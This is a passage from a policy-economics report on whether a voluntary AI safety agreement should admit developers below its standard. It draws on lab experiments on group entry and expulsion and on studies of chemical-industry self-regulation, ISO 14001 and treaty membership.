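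This loss became negligible after the industry set up Responsible Care, a shared safety programme, but only when the firm that had the accident was a member. Members were no better protected than non-members against accidents at other firms. If an AI agreement worked the same way, existing members would benefit from admitting the developer most likely to have an accident, because its accidents would then harm them less.

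*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* draws on the European chlorine industry to describe industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that its quality depends on the weakest contributor. If the same is true of AI, a careful developer may improve its reputation more by helping a careless one than by further improving its own safety.

But the share prices don't show that the plants became safer. Barnett and King think better communication with the public may explain the result, although they did not measure it. AI companies could likewise protect their reputations by admitting a weak developer and helping it with public relations, without making the public any safer.

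The two arguments can be weighed against each other using the earlier example, in which each original member loses 40 in credit when four entrants join. Assume that each of those members loses 1,000 if any developer has a serious accident. Admission then breaks even for them if it cuts each entrant's chance of an accident by one percentage point, since 4 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 40. That reduction seems achievable if the entrants accept help with their testing, but if they sign and change nothing, each original member loses the 40 with no reduction in risk.

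A shared label might also make outsiders associate the members more closely with one another. Suppose each member loses 1,000 if an accident happens at an outside developer, but 1,500 if it happens at a fellow member. While a developer with a 4 percent chance of an accident stays outside, each member's expected loss is 40. If joining cuts that chance to 3 percent, the expected loss rises to 45, even though the developer has become safer. The chemical industry had the opposite experience, and it isn't clear whether an AI agreement would resemble that case or this example.

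Yue and Ingram argue in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that self-regulation can protect a shared reputation if a body can inspect, punish and exclude members. They base this on the New York Clearing House Association, a group of banks. They also credit its success to the banks' earlier cooperation and close community, which rival AI developers may not have.

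### A separate provisional label

A body can avoid much of this conflict by listing the six compliant developers as full members and the four entrants as provisional ones. Outsiders then go back to giving each full member 100, so the member with a cost of 70 gains 30 again. The body can still help the entrants become safer.

The separate label also changes what an entrant gains by complying. Under the shared label, an entrant already earns 60 and would earn 70 if it met the standard, a gain of 10. As a provisional member, it earns nothing from the label until it meets the standard, and then it earns 100. An entrant with a compliance cost of 70 would therefore comply only as a provisional member.

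Such an entrant needs another reason to join, such as access to the members' tests or a clear route to full membership. Outsiders may also give provisional members some credit if enough of them later reach the standard.

All this depends on the body knowing which members comply. If it wrongly promotes one entrant, the full list has six compliant members out of seven and the credit drops to 86. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a user study with a simulated market of good and poor AI systems, in which some poor systems score well in outside tests. It argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if it reliably flags the poor systems. A provisional label could do this, but good test scores would not be a sound reason to remove it.

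Outsiders must also notice the difference between the two labels. LEED, a programme for green buildings, has four levels that are easy to rank, from Certified up to Platinum. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil is more confusing, because an organisation can be a member without being certified. Potoski and Prakash report that this caused some controversy when the Girl Scouts of the USA advertised its membership.

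A provisional label can also lose its meaning over time. Potoski and Prakash warn that a programme's sponsors may build a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken them. A body could do this by extending every deadline. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a say in rule changes or requiring a large majority to approve them. A body could apply the same safeguards to extensions.

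### Who relies on the label

Dilution does harm only if someone acts on the label. If full membership earned a developer 10 instead of 100, four bad entrants would cut that to 6, but a member with a compliance cost of 70 must already have had other reasons to comply. Potoski and Prakash point out that the public often doesn't reward good behaviour, and that many people who tell pollsters they favour green products don't buy them. Outsiders may also punish firms for staying out but not reward them for joining. Entrants would then escape punishment, and existing members would lose nothing.

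Regulators seem to respond to membership. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to firms in its voluntary 33/50 programme, but a study by Innes and Sam, cited by Potoski and Prakash, found that inspection rates fell by 6.6 percent for participants and rose by 8 percent for other firms. If a government treated an AI agreement this way, it would test a careless entrant's models less often. That could harm the public even if no member lost any credit.

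Better information about individual developers, such as the Future of Life Institute's grades, makes dilution less serious. Let $k$ be the share of the credit that comes from outsiders who know which developers comply. With six compliant members out of ten, a compliant member earns

$$100k + 60(1-k)$$

The member with a cost of 70 breaks even when $k$ is a quarter. But if the body does no checking of its own, that member will keep complying only if $k$ is at least two-thirds, because below that it does better by staying in the body and no longer complying. Independent grades can therefore keep a careful developer from leaving at a much lower $k$ than they would need to replace enforcement.

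A strict label can mislead outsiders too, if they take non-membership as a sign of danger. Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly the inverse of Akerlof's lemons model. If proving quality is free, the best sellers will prove theirs, and buyers will think less of those who don't. The next best sellers then have a reason to prove theirs, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

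But proving compliance usually costs money. Setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited could cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, according to the 2005 study by Potoski and Prakash. In a later review, they note that some firms may adopt the required practices but skip certification because the audit is too expensive. If five of ten nonmember developers do the same, outsiders who distrust all ten are wrong about half of them. Existing members may have little interest in correcting the mistake because, as Yue and Ingram note, they can put rivals at a disadvantage by controlling access.

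A provisional label would not help those five developers, because it would mark them as falling short of a standard they already meet. They need an audit they can afford, perhaps with fees based on a developer's size.

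## Laboratory experiments on letting newcomers into a cooperating group

The models so far predict an entrant's behaviour from its costs, its benefits and the chance of getting caught. They don't show whether a careless newcomer picks up better habits from careful members, or whether the members become less careful because they expect the newcomer to be careless. Economists have tested both possibilities by having people, mostly students, play two standard games for small amounts of money.

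The public-goods game has the same structure as the earlier example of ten developers deciding whether to run safety tests. *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) used a version in which each of 16 players has 10 experimental dollars per round. Every dollar a player puts into a shared account pays 20 cents to each of the 16. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 dollars. If one player keeps the 10 dollars while the other 15 contribute everything, that player gets 40 and the others get 30.

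In the minimum-effort game, each player chooses a level of effort from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice limits what everyone can earn. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006), a player gets 20 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest choice, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own choice. If four players all choose 7, each earns 90 cents. If one of them drops to 3, that player earns 50 cents and the other three earn 10 cents each. A player therefore has a financial reason to choose less than 7 only if they expect someone else to do so.

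AI developers probably face some of both. Skipping tests saves a developer money whatever its rivals do, but the industry's reputation may depend on its least careful member.

Players outside the group can't hurt it in either game, so neither game includes the risk of refusing a newcomer. Outsiders also don't react to who belongs to the group, so these experiments can't test whether a bad member makes a label less credible.

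### Adding members slowly

Large groups do badly in the minimum-effort game because a player needs more confidence in each of the others as the group grows. Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 6 and expects everyone else to choose one or the other. Compared with choosing 6, choosing 7 gains the player 10 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 10 cents if any of them doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. A player with a single partner therefore has to be 50 percent sure of that partner, while a player with eleven others who choose independently has to be about 94 percent sure of each one.

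Earlier experiments that Weber collected fit this. By the fifth round, the lowest choice was 7 in 86 percent of 37 pairs, but it had fallen to 1 in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people.

Weber tested whether a group could avoid this by starting small. Five sessions began with all twelve players. Another twelve sessions began with two players and added the rest on a schedule that everyone knew, nearly always one at a time. In nine of these, the waiting players could see the group's lowest choice in every round. In the other three, they waited in a different room and learned nothing about the earlier rounds.

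| How the group reached twelve players | Sessions | Lowest choice in the fourth round with twelve players |
|---|---|---|
| Started with twelve | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew slowly, entrants saw the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew slowly, entrants saw nothing | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

Slow growth did not help in the three sessions where entrants couldn't see how the group had behaved. In each of them, at least six of the ten entrants chose a number below 7 in their first round. When entrants saw the group's history, slow growth often worked, but four of the nine groups still ended up at 1. If each session counts as one observation, the advantage of slow growth over starting with twelve players is only weakly significant (one-tailed p of about 0.1).

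In the sessions with growth, the lowest choice fell 34 times, and 24 of those drops came in a round when the group had just grown. In one session the players seem to have concluded that the lowest choice drops by one whenever somebody joins. Several then lowered their own choices before the newcomer had done anything, which is close to what opponents of early admission fear.

Weber also describes a related experiment where a "manager" decided when to add players. All four managers expanded too quickly, and the lowest choice dropped. Two of them started over and added players more slowly, and their groups reached twelve players with lowest choices of 6 and 7. Weber suggests that adding players when a group meets certain conditions may work better than adding them on a fixed schedule. For a safety agreement, that could mean admitting the next developer only once the previous entrant has met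 the standard.

The players whom Weber added had no bad record. Salmon and Weber (2017), in *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups*, tested something closer to early admission. They created one efficient group and one inefficient one, then let people move from the second to the first. They compared free movement with a limit of one entrant per round and with an entry exam, and describe both restrictions as effective. So a body may be able to control the damage by admitting only a few entrants at a time, even if it doesn't test them first.

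The pace of growth also matters in the public-goods game, where a player can earn more by cheating. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, varied how fast groups grew in a setting where larger groups could produce more for everyone. Slow growth led to more cooperation than fast growth and left both existing members and entrants better off.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument for starting treaties small was about who votes on the rules. Nobody votes on rules in Weber's game. Slow growth helps there because it gives people good reason to trust one another, so what entrants know about the group matters. If the members of an AI agreement keep their audit results private, even from an entrant, the entrant joins much as Weber's players did from the other room. Showing the entrant those results in confidence would be an easy remedy.

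### Open entry with and without sanctions

When anyone can join any group and nobody can punish, cooperators have trouble getting away from free-riders. *Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* (Charness and Yang, 2008) cites a 1999 experiment by Ehrhart and Keser with these rules. Cooperative players kept changing groups to get away from free-riders, and contributions averaged only 52 percent.

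Ahn, Isaac and Salmon's *Endogenous Group Formation* (2008) compared free entry and exit with rules that restricted either entry or exit, and found that the rules significantly affected how people behaved. Their *Coming and going* (2009) used a shared good that becomes less valuable as a group gets crowded. Restricting entry raised average earnings for some players, and for a given group size, members contributed more under this rule. This kind of crowding could limit access to a consortium's few expert testers, but would not affect its shared written findings. Charness and Yang caution that an earlier paper by the same three economists had a "highly unusual" payoff structure, and that average earnings in it never rose above 42.5 percent of what was possible.

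Sanctions can make open entry work much better. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran an experiment with 84 people in seven groups of twelve. In each of 30 rounds, every player chose between a community with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each community's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Members of the community with sanctions then saw what the others had contributed and could pay one token to take three from another member or give that member one.

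*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports the original figures along with a replication. In the first round, 37 percent of the players chose the community with sanctions. By the last round 93 percent had, and they contributed an average of 19.3 tokens, compared with 3.2 for the few who remained outside.

These figures show that many former low contributors changed. At least 47 of the 78 final members had begun in the community without sanctions, where the average first contribution was 7.2 tokens. If those 47 had kept contributing at that rate, the members' average would have been at most about 12. This is probably the best laboratory evidence that free-riders can improve after joining, but these players joined a community whose members could fine them in the same round.

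Before the fifth round, the early members of the community with sanctions also earned less, about 37 tokens per round compared with about 43 in the other community. They moved ahead only later. An AI developer that agreed to strict sanctions before its rivals might face a similar period of lower earnings, and it might not have the patience to wait it out.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria set in advance for membership, contributions and earnings. In Oxford only 64 percent of players had chosen sanctions by the end, and in Oxford and Warsaw members did not earn significantly more than outsiders. In Valencia 92 percent joined the group with sanctions, but they contributed on average only 10.7 of their 20 tokens. So a community can have sanctions and nearly full membership and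 still get only about half of the contributions it wants.

Newcomers could enter these communities as fast as they liked, which seems to conflict with Weber's finding that groups should grow slowly. The difference may come partly from how much damage one newcomer can do. In a community of twelve, when one member contributes nothing, each of the others loses about 2.7 tokens out of 52. In Weber's game, a newcomer who chooses 1 turns each other player's gain of 90 cents into a loss of 30 cents. Slow entry is therefore most important where the weakest member can undo everyone else's work, or where the body has no sanctions to correct a bad start.

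Sanctions among equals can also be misused. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that people in many places punish those who contribute, not just those who don't. Lo Iacono and colleagues warn against applying their own results to places with different cultural traditions. AI companies would have another motive to misuse sanctions, because the member they punish may be a competitor.

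### The threat of expulsion

Cinyabuguma and colleagues tested a harsher measure, expulsion. They recruited 128 students at Brown University, in eight sessions of 16, to play games of 15 rounds. After every round except the last, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could vote to expel anyone. If half of the members agreed, the expelled player moved permanently to a second group, where each player had only 5 experimental dollars per round.

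Half of the sessions started with a game in which nobody could expel anyone. Contributions fell from 67 percent of the players' money in the first round to 8 percent in the last. When the same people then played with expulsion, contributions in the original group began at 83 percent and reached about 98 percent by the twelfth round. On average these groups expelled 4.5 of their 16 members, so the high compliance rate covered only 72 percent of the original members. Even counting the expelled players, average contributions and earnings were higher than without expulsion.

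Groups that had the power to expel from the beginning used it less, removing an average of 2.25 members in their first game and 1.25 in their second. The more expulsion votes a player received without being forced out, the more that player tended to contribute in the next round. An AI body could imitate this with a formal vote of warning, which would do it far less harm than losing a member.

Barrett's theory suggests that members will often forgive a cheat if expelling it would hurt them too. Expulsion did hurt the remaining players in this experiment. Most of those they expelled had been contributing, about 6 of their 10 dollars on average, and most soon contributed nothing in the second group. A purely self-interested player who believed the others were the same would never have voted to expel anyone. The students did, perhaps because free-riding annoyed them. Each successful vote cost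 a voter about one real cent, compared with earnings of around $25 for the whole session. A company voting to expel an important AI developer would have much more to lose, and its lawyers might advise against it.

The students also knew who was contributing least. Every player they expelled was either the lowest contributor or someone who gave nearly as little and was expelled at the same time. Members of an AI agreement who judge each other by public records might expel the developer that publishes least instead of the one that tests least.

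Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when members could no longer vote to expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think that relying on the threat of expulsion had kept members from learning to trust one another. Contributions fell much less at the end of other experiments where high contributors ended up in groups together. A developer that expects the AI race to end soon is in much the same position as a player in the last round.

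A single deadline has the same weakness. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, groups could expel members only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. Some groups also voted after the tenth round on whether to punish the remaining members, and the threat of this vote raised contributions in the rounds before it. This suggests that a body should schedule another review of provisional members after promoting them.

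### Mergers and second chances

Charness and Yang let groups exclude people and take them back, whereas the players expelled in the Brown experiment could never return. They placed nine people in three groups of three to play a public-goods game. After every three rounds, players could leave their group or vote to exclude others. Groups and unattached players could then merge if at least 60 percent of each side agreed. Everyone could see the average contributions of the groups and players they might merge with.

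Contributions averaged 91 percent in one version of this game and 84 percent in another, with 117 players in total. These averages exclude the final three rounds of each 15-round game and players who were on their own. Among 54 people in groups with fixed membership, contributions fell to between 20 and 30 percent by the end.

Charness and Yang classify 39 of the 117 players as "redeemed" because they contributed little at first and nearly everything later. They admit the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The players received new identification numbers halfway through the experiment, which erased any bad reputation. An AI developer can't erase its record so easily, so members may be slower to give it another chance.

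The value of each contribution rose with every additional member, up to nine members in the first version and four in the second. Groups of six or more formed 46 times in the first version and 7 times in the second. Among groups with at least four members, 78 percent in the first version stayed intact until the next round of voting, compared with 43 percent in the second. Members had more reason to keep a newcomer who made everyone's contributions worth more.

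Letting players leave can harm a group. Players were more likely to leave when they contributed well above their group's average, so a badly performing group tended to lose the people it most needed. Akerlof described the same pattern in markets, except that here the departing players could look for a better group.

Members could inspect a candidate's record before voting on a merger and preferred candidates that contributed more, so these mergers only roughly resemble early admission. An excluded player could build a better record in a small group and then join a larger one. AI developers that fall short of a standard could similarly form a smaller group with its own tests and apply to join the main agreement later. *Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* studied exit and mergers in the game where the weakest player determines the result. Large, efficient groups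 came to dominate most of the communities in the experiment, and players who were doubtful at first eventually adopted the high standard.

### Newcomers that cannot keep up

In the games that Weber, Cinyabuguma and colleagues, Charness and Yang, and Lo Iacono and colleagues describe, all players start with the same resources and face the same costs. The only poorer players were those the groups at Brown had expelled, and they could not rejoin. A low contributor could contribute more but prefers not to, or doubts that others will. The results therefore apply better to developers that are unwilling to comply than to those that are unable.

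In *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs*, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2010) let players show that they were willing to sacrifice part of what they could earn privately. They found that these sacrifices helped groups to form and reduced free-riding. People who intend to free-ride have less reason to make the sacrifice, but a small AI developer might fail to meet a similar entry requirement simply because it has no money to spare.

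Weber's game can be adapted to include a weaker entrant. Suppose effort costs eleven players the usual 10 cents per unit but costs the twelfth, the entrant, 25 cents. If the others all choose 7, the entrant loses 15 cents by matching them and earns 15 cents by choosing 1. Seeing the group's history of cooperation won't change that. A fine of more than 30 cents for not matching would make matching the better choice, but the entrant would still lose money and would probably leave.

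Paying the twelfth member to comply would cost the other eleven much less than putting up with its low effort. Once they had adjusted to a lowest choice of 1, each would earn 30 cents instead of 90, so together they would lose $6.60. A payment of just over 30 cents, or about 3 cents from each, would be enough to make the twelfth choose 7.

Paying to help an entrant would gain members less in the public-goods game, because it would secure only one more contribution. In either game, members would need some way to check the entrant's costs, because a developer that could afford to comply might claim otherwise to get the payment.

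## Statistical studies of industry programmes that admitted weak performers

The students in those experiments risked only a few dollars, whereas companies in voluntary industry programmes have investors, competitors and regulators to consider. Some of these companies joined while they were performing badly. The fullest evidence comes from the American chemical industry, because US law requires its factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release.

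Most studies of these programmes compare firms that joined with firms that did not, so selection effects can distort the results in either direction. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, they may end up less healthy than those who did not, even though the drug helped them.

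Researchers have a few partial remedies. They can adjust for recorded differences between firms, such as size. They can compare each firm with itself before and after it joined, which removes the effect of any trait that stays the same. Or they can look for an "instrument", something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect its pollution.

### A treaty that countries signed once they complied

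A country that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promises not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday dealings with foreigners. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

The records cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Non-signatories had restrictions in 76 percent of the years on record, and signatories in 26 percent. But the IMF generally urged a country to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. Von Stein shows that these countries already behaved much like signatories in those years. Her statistical model allows for reasons to sign that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment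 to open markets, and she concluded that signing itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract countries that already intend to comply and also keep them complying when they are later tempted to stop. They added that a country might lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for the improvement. Von Stein had considered this and doubted it, partly because countries had the fewest restrictions in the year they signed and slightly more afterwards.

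Her estimate of the effect was 13 points, where Simmons had found 27. When Simmons and Hopkins removed the correction for hidden selection from her model, the estimate rose only to 16. Most of the gap came from other modelling choices, mainly how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) used looser assumptions in their reanalysis, *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, and found that both sides were partly right. Signing did hold countries to their promise, but the effect was smaller than Simmons had first estimated and lasted longer.

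Article VIII comes close to requiring members to prove they comply before they join, so it can't show what happens when a body admits members that still fall short. It also illustrates why a high compliance rate under such a rule is weak evidence that membership works, and it suggests that if developers improve in order to get in, a body that admits them early may lose some of that improvement.

### How Responsible Care took in its members

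The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such entry test. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and the Bhopal disaster had damaged the reputation of every company in it. The industry's main trade association ratified the programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership, so the programme enrolled all existing members at once, however much they polluted.

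The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it didn't set a pollution standard that members had to meet. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association told members to move at their own pace, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

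This is early admission with no deadline, and its defenders expected it to work for much the same reasons that defenders of early admission give today. They thought weak companies would learn from strong ones, absorb their values and feel embarrassed in front of their peers. The association held thousands of meetings a year where this could happen.

### What happened to members' pollution

King and Lenox published their test of the programme in 2000. They used official pollution reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They used each factory's number of employees and line of business to estimate its expected pollution, then measured how far its reported pollution was above or below that estimate.

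Responsible Care's members in 1990 were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more than expected for their size and business. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 also polluted more than those that stayed out. King and Lenox found little difference between these entrants and the existing members, and no sign that clean companies were leaving to avoid the association's reputation. This is some evidence against the collapse that Akerlof's model of used cars predicts. But leaving Responsible Care also meant leaving the trade association, so companies may have had other reasons to stay.

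Members then improved more slowly than outsiders, relative to what King and Lenox expected of each firm. The difference was small, about a tenth of the typical variation in firms' yearly results, and was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself.

King and Lenox also measured total pollution before and after the programme began. The table uses their coefficients to show how much faster firms and factories cut their pollution each year from 1990 onwards than in the three years before.

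| Comparison | Outsiders, percentage points per year | Members, percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 11 | 2 |
| Firms, each compared with itself | 12 | 1 |
| Factories | 13 | 6 |
| Factories, each compared with itself | 19 | 11 |

King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than they had before the programme. That fits the results for firms, but factories owned by members did start improving faster. The factory results give more weight to companies that own many factories, so large members may have done better than small ones. In every row of the table, improvement sped up more among non-members than among members.

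One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew public attention to companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with outsiders understates the programme's benefit, because any improvement it caused among outsiders makes members look worse. An AI agreement could put similar pressure on outsiders by making it more embarrassing to stay out.

Members might also have faced less pressure once they joined. After an accident, a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. Participants in the 33/50 programme received fewer government inspections, which suggests another way membership might reduce pressure.

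### Correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 chemical plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with a statistically equivalent plant outside it. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equals about four years of reductions.

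The method relies on companies joining as a whole while pollution happens at each plant. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway, and its plant in Louisiana joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme should show the effect of membership. The comparison works only if Dow's experience in New Jersey doesn't make it easier to cut pollution in Louisiana. For companies with a single plant, the study used other instruments, including whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

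An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covers fewer plants and reports that pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent, but only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the effect is much less certain than the published figure suggests. But the draft also found no reduction on average. It concluded that the companies that joined were mainly those that found it hard to cut pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was in a simple comparison, but it still found no benefit after correcting for this.

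The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that the programme improved members' safety. Incentives could explain the difference. An explosion is very costly for the company that owns the plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI developers respond in the same way, an entrant will probably adopt practices that protect its own business, such as securing its model weights, before those that mostly protect the public.

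### After the association required outside audits

By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so a member could carry out most of the programme just by obeying the law. The programme had lost most of its depth even though nobody had weakened its text. As governments pass laws on testing and reporting, an AI agreement could lose its depth in the same way unless its standard is updated.

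The association announced that year that outside auditors would have to certify every member. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system that had replaced the old codes, and to a security programme with outside verification. The audits began in 2005. Every member had to complete one by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

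Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

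These results will disappoint anyone who hopes that audits alone can fix a programme that admitted weak members, but there are possible explanations. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing its pollution, not how much it polluted. Some companies may have started preparing in 2002, and the comparison would have missed any improvement they made before 2005. A 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found hints of a larger drop in members' emissions in 2009 and 2010, although these depended on how the model was set up.

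The draft also notes that the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply. As in the repeated game described earlier, better detection deters little if it never leads to expulsion.

### Programmes with and without an audit at the door

The ISO 14001 standard seems to have done better. In a draft that reviews the research, Vidovic and colleagues judge the studies by Potoski and Prakash and by Michael Toffel the most systematic. The two studies used different methods, and both found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. But a 2005 study by King and others found no link between certification and lower emissions.

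Responsible Care modelled its audits on ISO 14001, yet only ISO 14001 shows a benefit. The timing of the audits may explain the difference. A facility has to pass an audit before it can get an ISO 14001 certificate, so only those that expect to pass have much reason to apply. Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that were already members, some of which might never have applied if they had needed to pass an audit first. If so, part of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may be a selection effect that the studies failed to remove.

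Toffel and Michael Russo also found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 soon after its introduction performed better than those certified later. They attribute this to environmental leaders moving quickly when they see a chance to stand out. Later applicants to an AI agreement may likewise be less committed than its founders, even if all meet the same entry test.

The evidence on programmes that relied on members' own reports is mostly unfavourable. Jorge Rivera, Peter de Leon and Charles Koerber studied Sustainable Slopes, a programme for American ski areas, and found that participants performed no better than other ski areas. Several studies of 33/50, a programme to reduce releases of toxic chemicals, found a benefit, and several others found none. Vidovic and Khanna showed that emissions were already falling, so a study that ignores this trend will overstate the programme's effect.

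| Programme | Entry test | Outside audit | Sanction | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Article VIII | Few or no restrictions, in practice | IMF reviews each country yearly | Damage to reputation | Fewer restrictions, by a disputed amount |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | No pollution test | None, apart from optional peer review from 1996 | Expulsion, never used | Pollution no better or worse; better accident record |
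| Responsible Care, from 2005 | No pollution test | Required after joining | Expulsion, never used by the time of the 2013 draft | No discernible change in emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Must pass an audit | Required | Loss of certificate | Larger emission cuts in two studies, none in another |
| Sustainable Slopes | None | None | None | No better than non-participants |
| 33/50 | None | None | None | Studies disagree |

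The table contains too few programmes to separate the effect of an entry test from that of an audit, because programmes with one tend to have the other. The laboratory experiments suggest that open entry works when a body is willing to expel weak members, but the table can't show whether this is true because none of its programmes regularly did so. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay from the Tuck School of Business, King argues that successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and have impartial checks on compliance. Responsible Care introduced such checks in 2005. Its results since then are consistent with his view that a programme needs both, but they don't prove it.

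### Entrants and existing members

The studies give more evidence on whether entrants improved than on whether existing members slackened. King and Lenox's comparison of each firm with itself is the most useful for entrants, because it depends on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Membership in their sample grew from 130 to 160 companies over that time. On their measure, the estimated effect of membership on yearly improvement was −0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.01. Taken at face value, this range allows for almost none of the learning that the programme's supporters expected.

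Gamper-Rabindran and Finger doubt that King and Lenox's result for late entrants to Responsible Care should be taken at face value. Few plants changed status, and King and Lenox filled gaps in their data on factory size with production figures that may be close to meaningless. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Errors like this can hide a real effect in either direction. It is fair to conclude that nobody has found an improvement among the late entrants, though there may have been one.

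Their own estimate mixes entrants with founding members. The study of outside audits leaves entrants out altogether. Vidovic and colleagues' draft includes only plants that stayed inside or outside the programme throughout, to keep the two groups separate. Their finding is therefore about how long-standing members responded to stricter checks.

None of these studies shows whether existing members did less because weak companies joined them. Members fell behind outsiders, but nearly all of them had joined at the start, so later entrants can hardly explain most of the gap. The gap could have come from weaker outside pressure or from the kind of company that belonged to the association. For the formula given at the beginning, the studies provide a rough estimate of the effect on the entrant but almost no evidence about the effect on each existing member.

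Researchers could probably test this with the same pollution reports. Some lines of business gained a heavily polluting member during the 1990s and others did not. If careless entrants make existing members careless, those in the entrant's line of business should have slowed down more than the rest after it joined. This is probably the right comparison, because Barnett and King found that an accident hurt the share prices of other firms in the same line of business.

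### Why AI developers are harder to study

The chemical studies depend on pollution reports that the law required companies to file every year, whether or not they had joined a programme. But the companies filled in the reports themselves, and King and Lenox note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. AI developers have no measure equivalent to pounds of toxic emissions. Researchers can count the safety practices a developer has adopted, but this is more like counting how many of Responsible Care's codes a chemical company had put in place, and a company could follow those codes while its pollution rose.

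The small number of AI developers is just as serious a problem. King and Lenox had 8,908 yearly observations of firms, enough to detect a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much results typically vary). With one measurement each of ten developers inside an agreement and ten outside, the difference would have to be more than ten times as large for researchers to have a good chance of finding it. Measuring the same developers every year would help only somewhat, because each developer's results would probably be similar from year to year.

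The method that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used for companies with several plants wouldn't work either, because an AI developer generally has one safety policy and a few leading models, not dozens of plants under different local regulators. Researchers would need another reason why one developer joined and a similar one did not, such as applications closing just before the second one applied.

An AI body could easily collect some of the missing information. It could run the same tests on every applicant before deciding whether to admit it, then repeat them a year later on those it admitted and on any rejected applicants willing to take part. Twenty developers would still be a small sample, but researchers could at least see whether an entrant had changed since it applied.

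## Case histories of bodies that admitted members below standard

The histories of four bodies can show how each dealt with particular laggards, which an average over thousands of chemical plants can't. After 1979, every American utility with a nuclear plant joined one safety institute, whatever state its plants were in. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time and money to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which asks governments to publish what they earn from oil, gas and mining, admits countries as candidates and assesses them later. The European Union mostly made countries reform before they joined, but it admitted Bulgaria and Romania with reforms unfinished.

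### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

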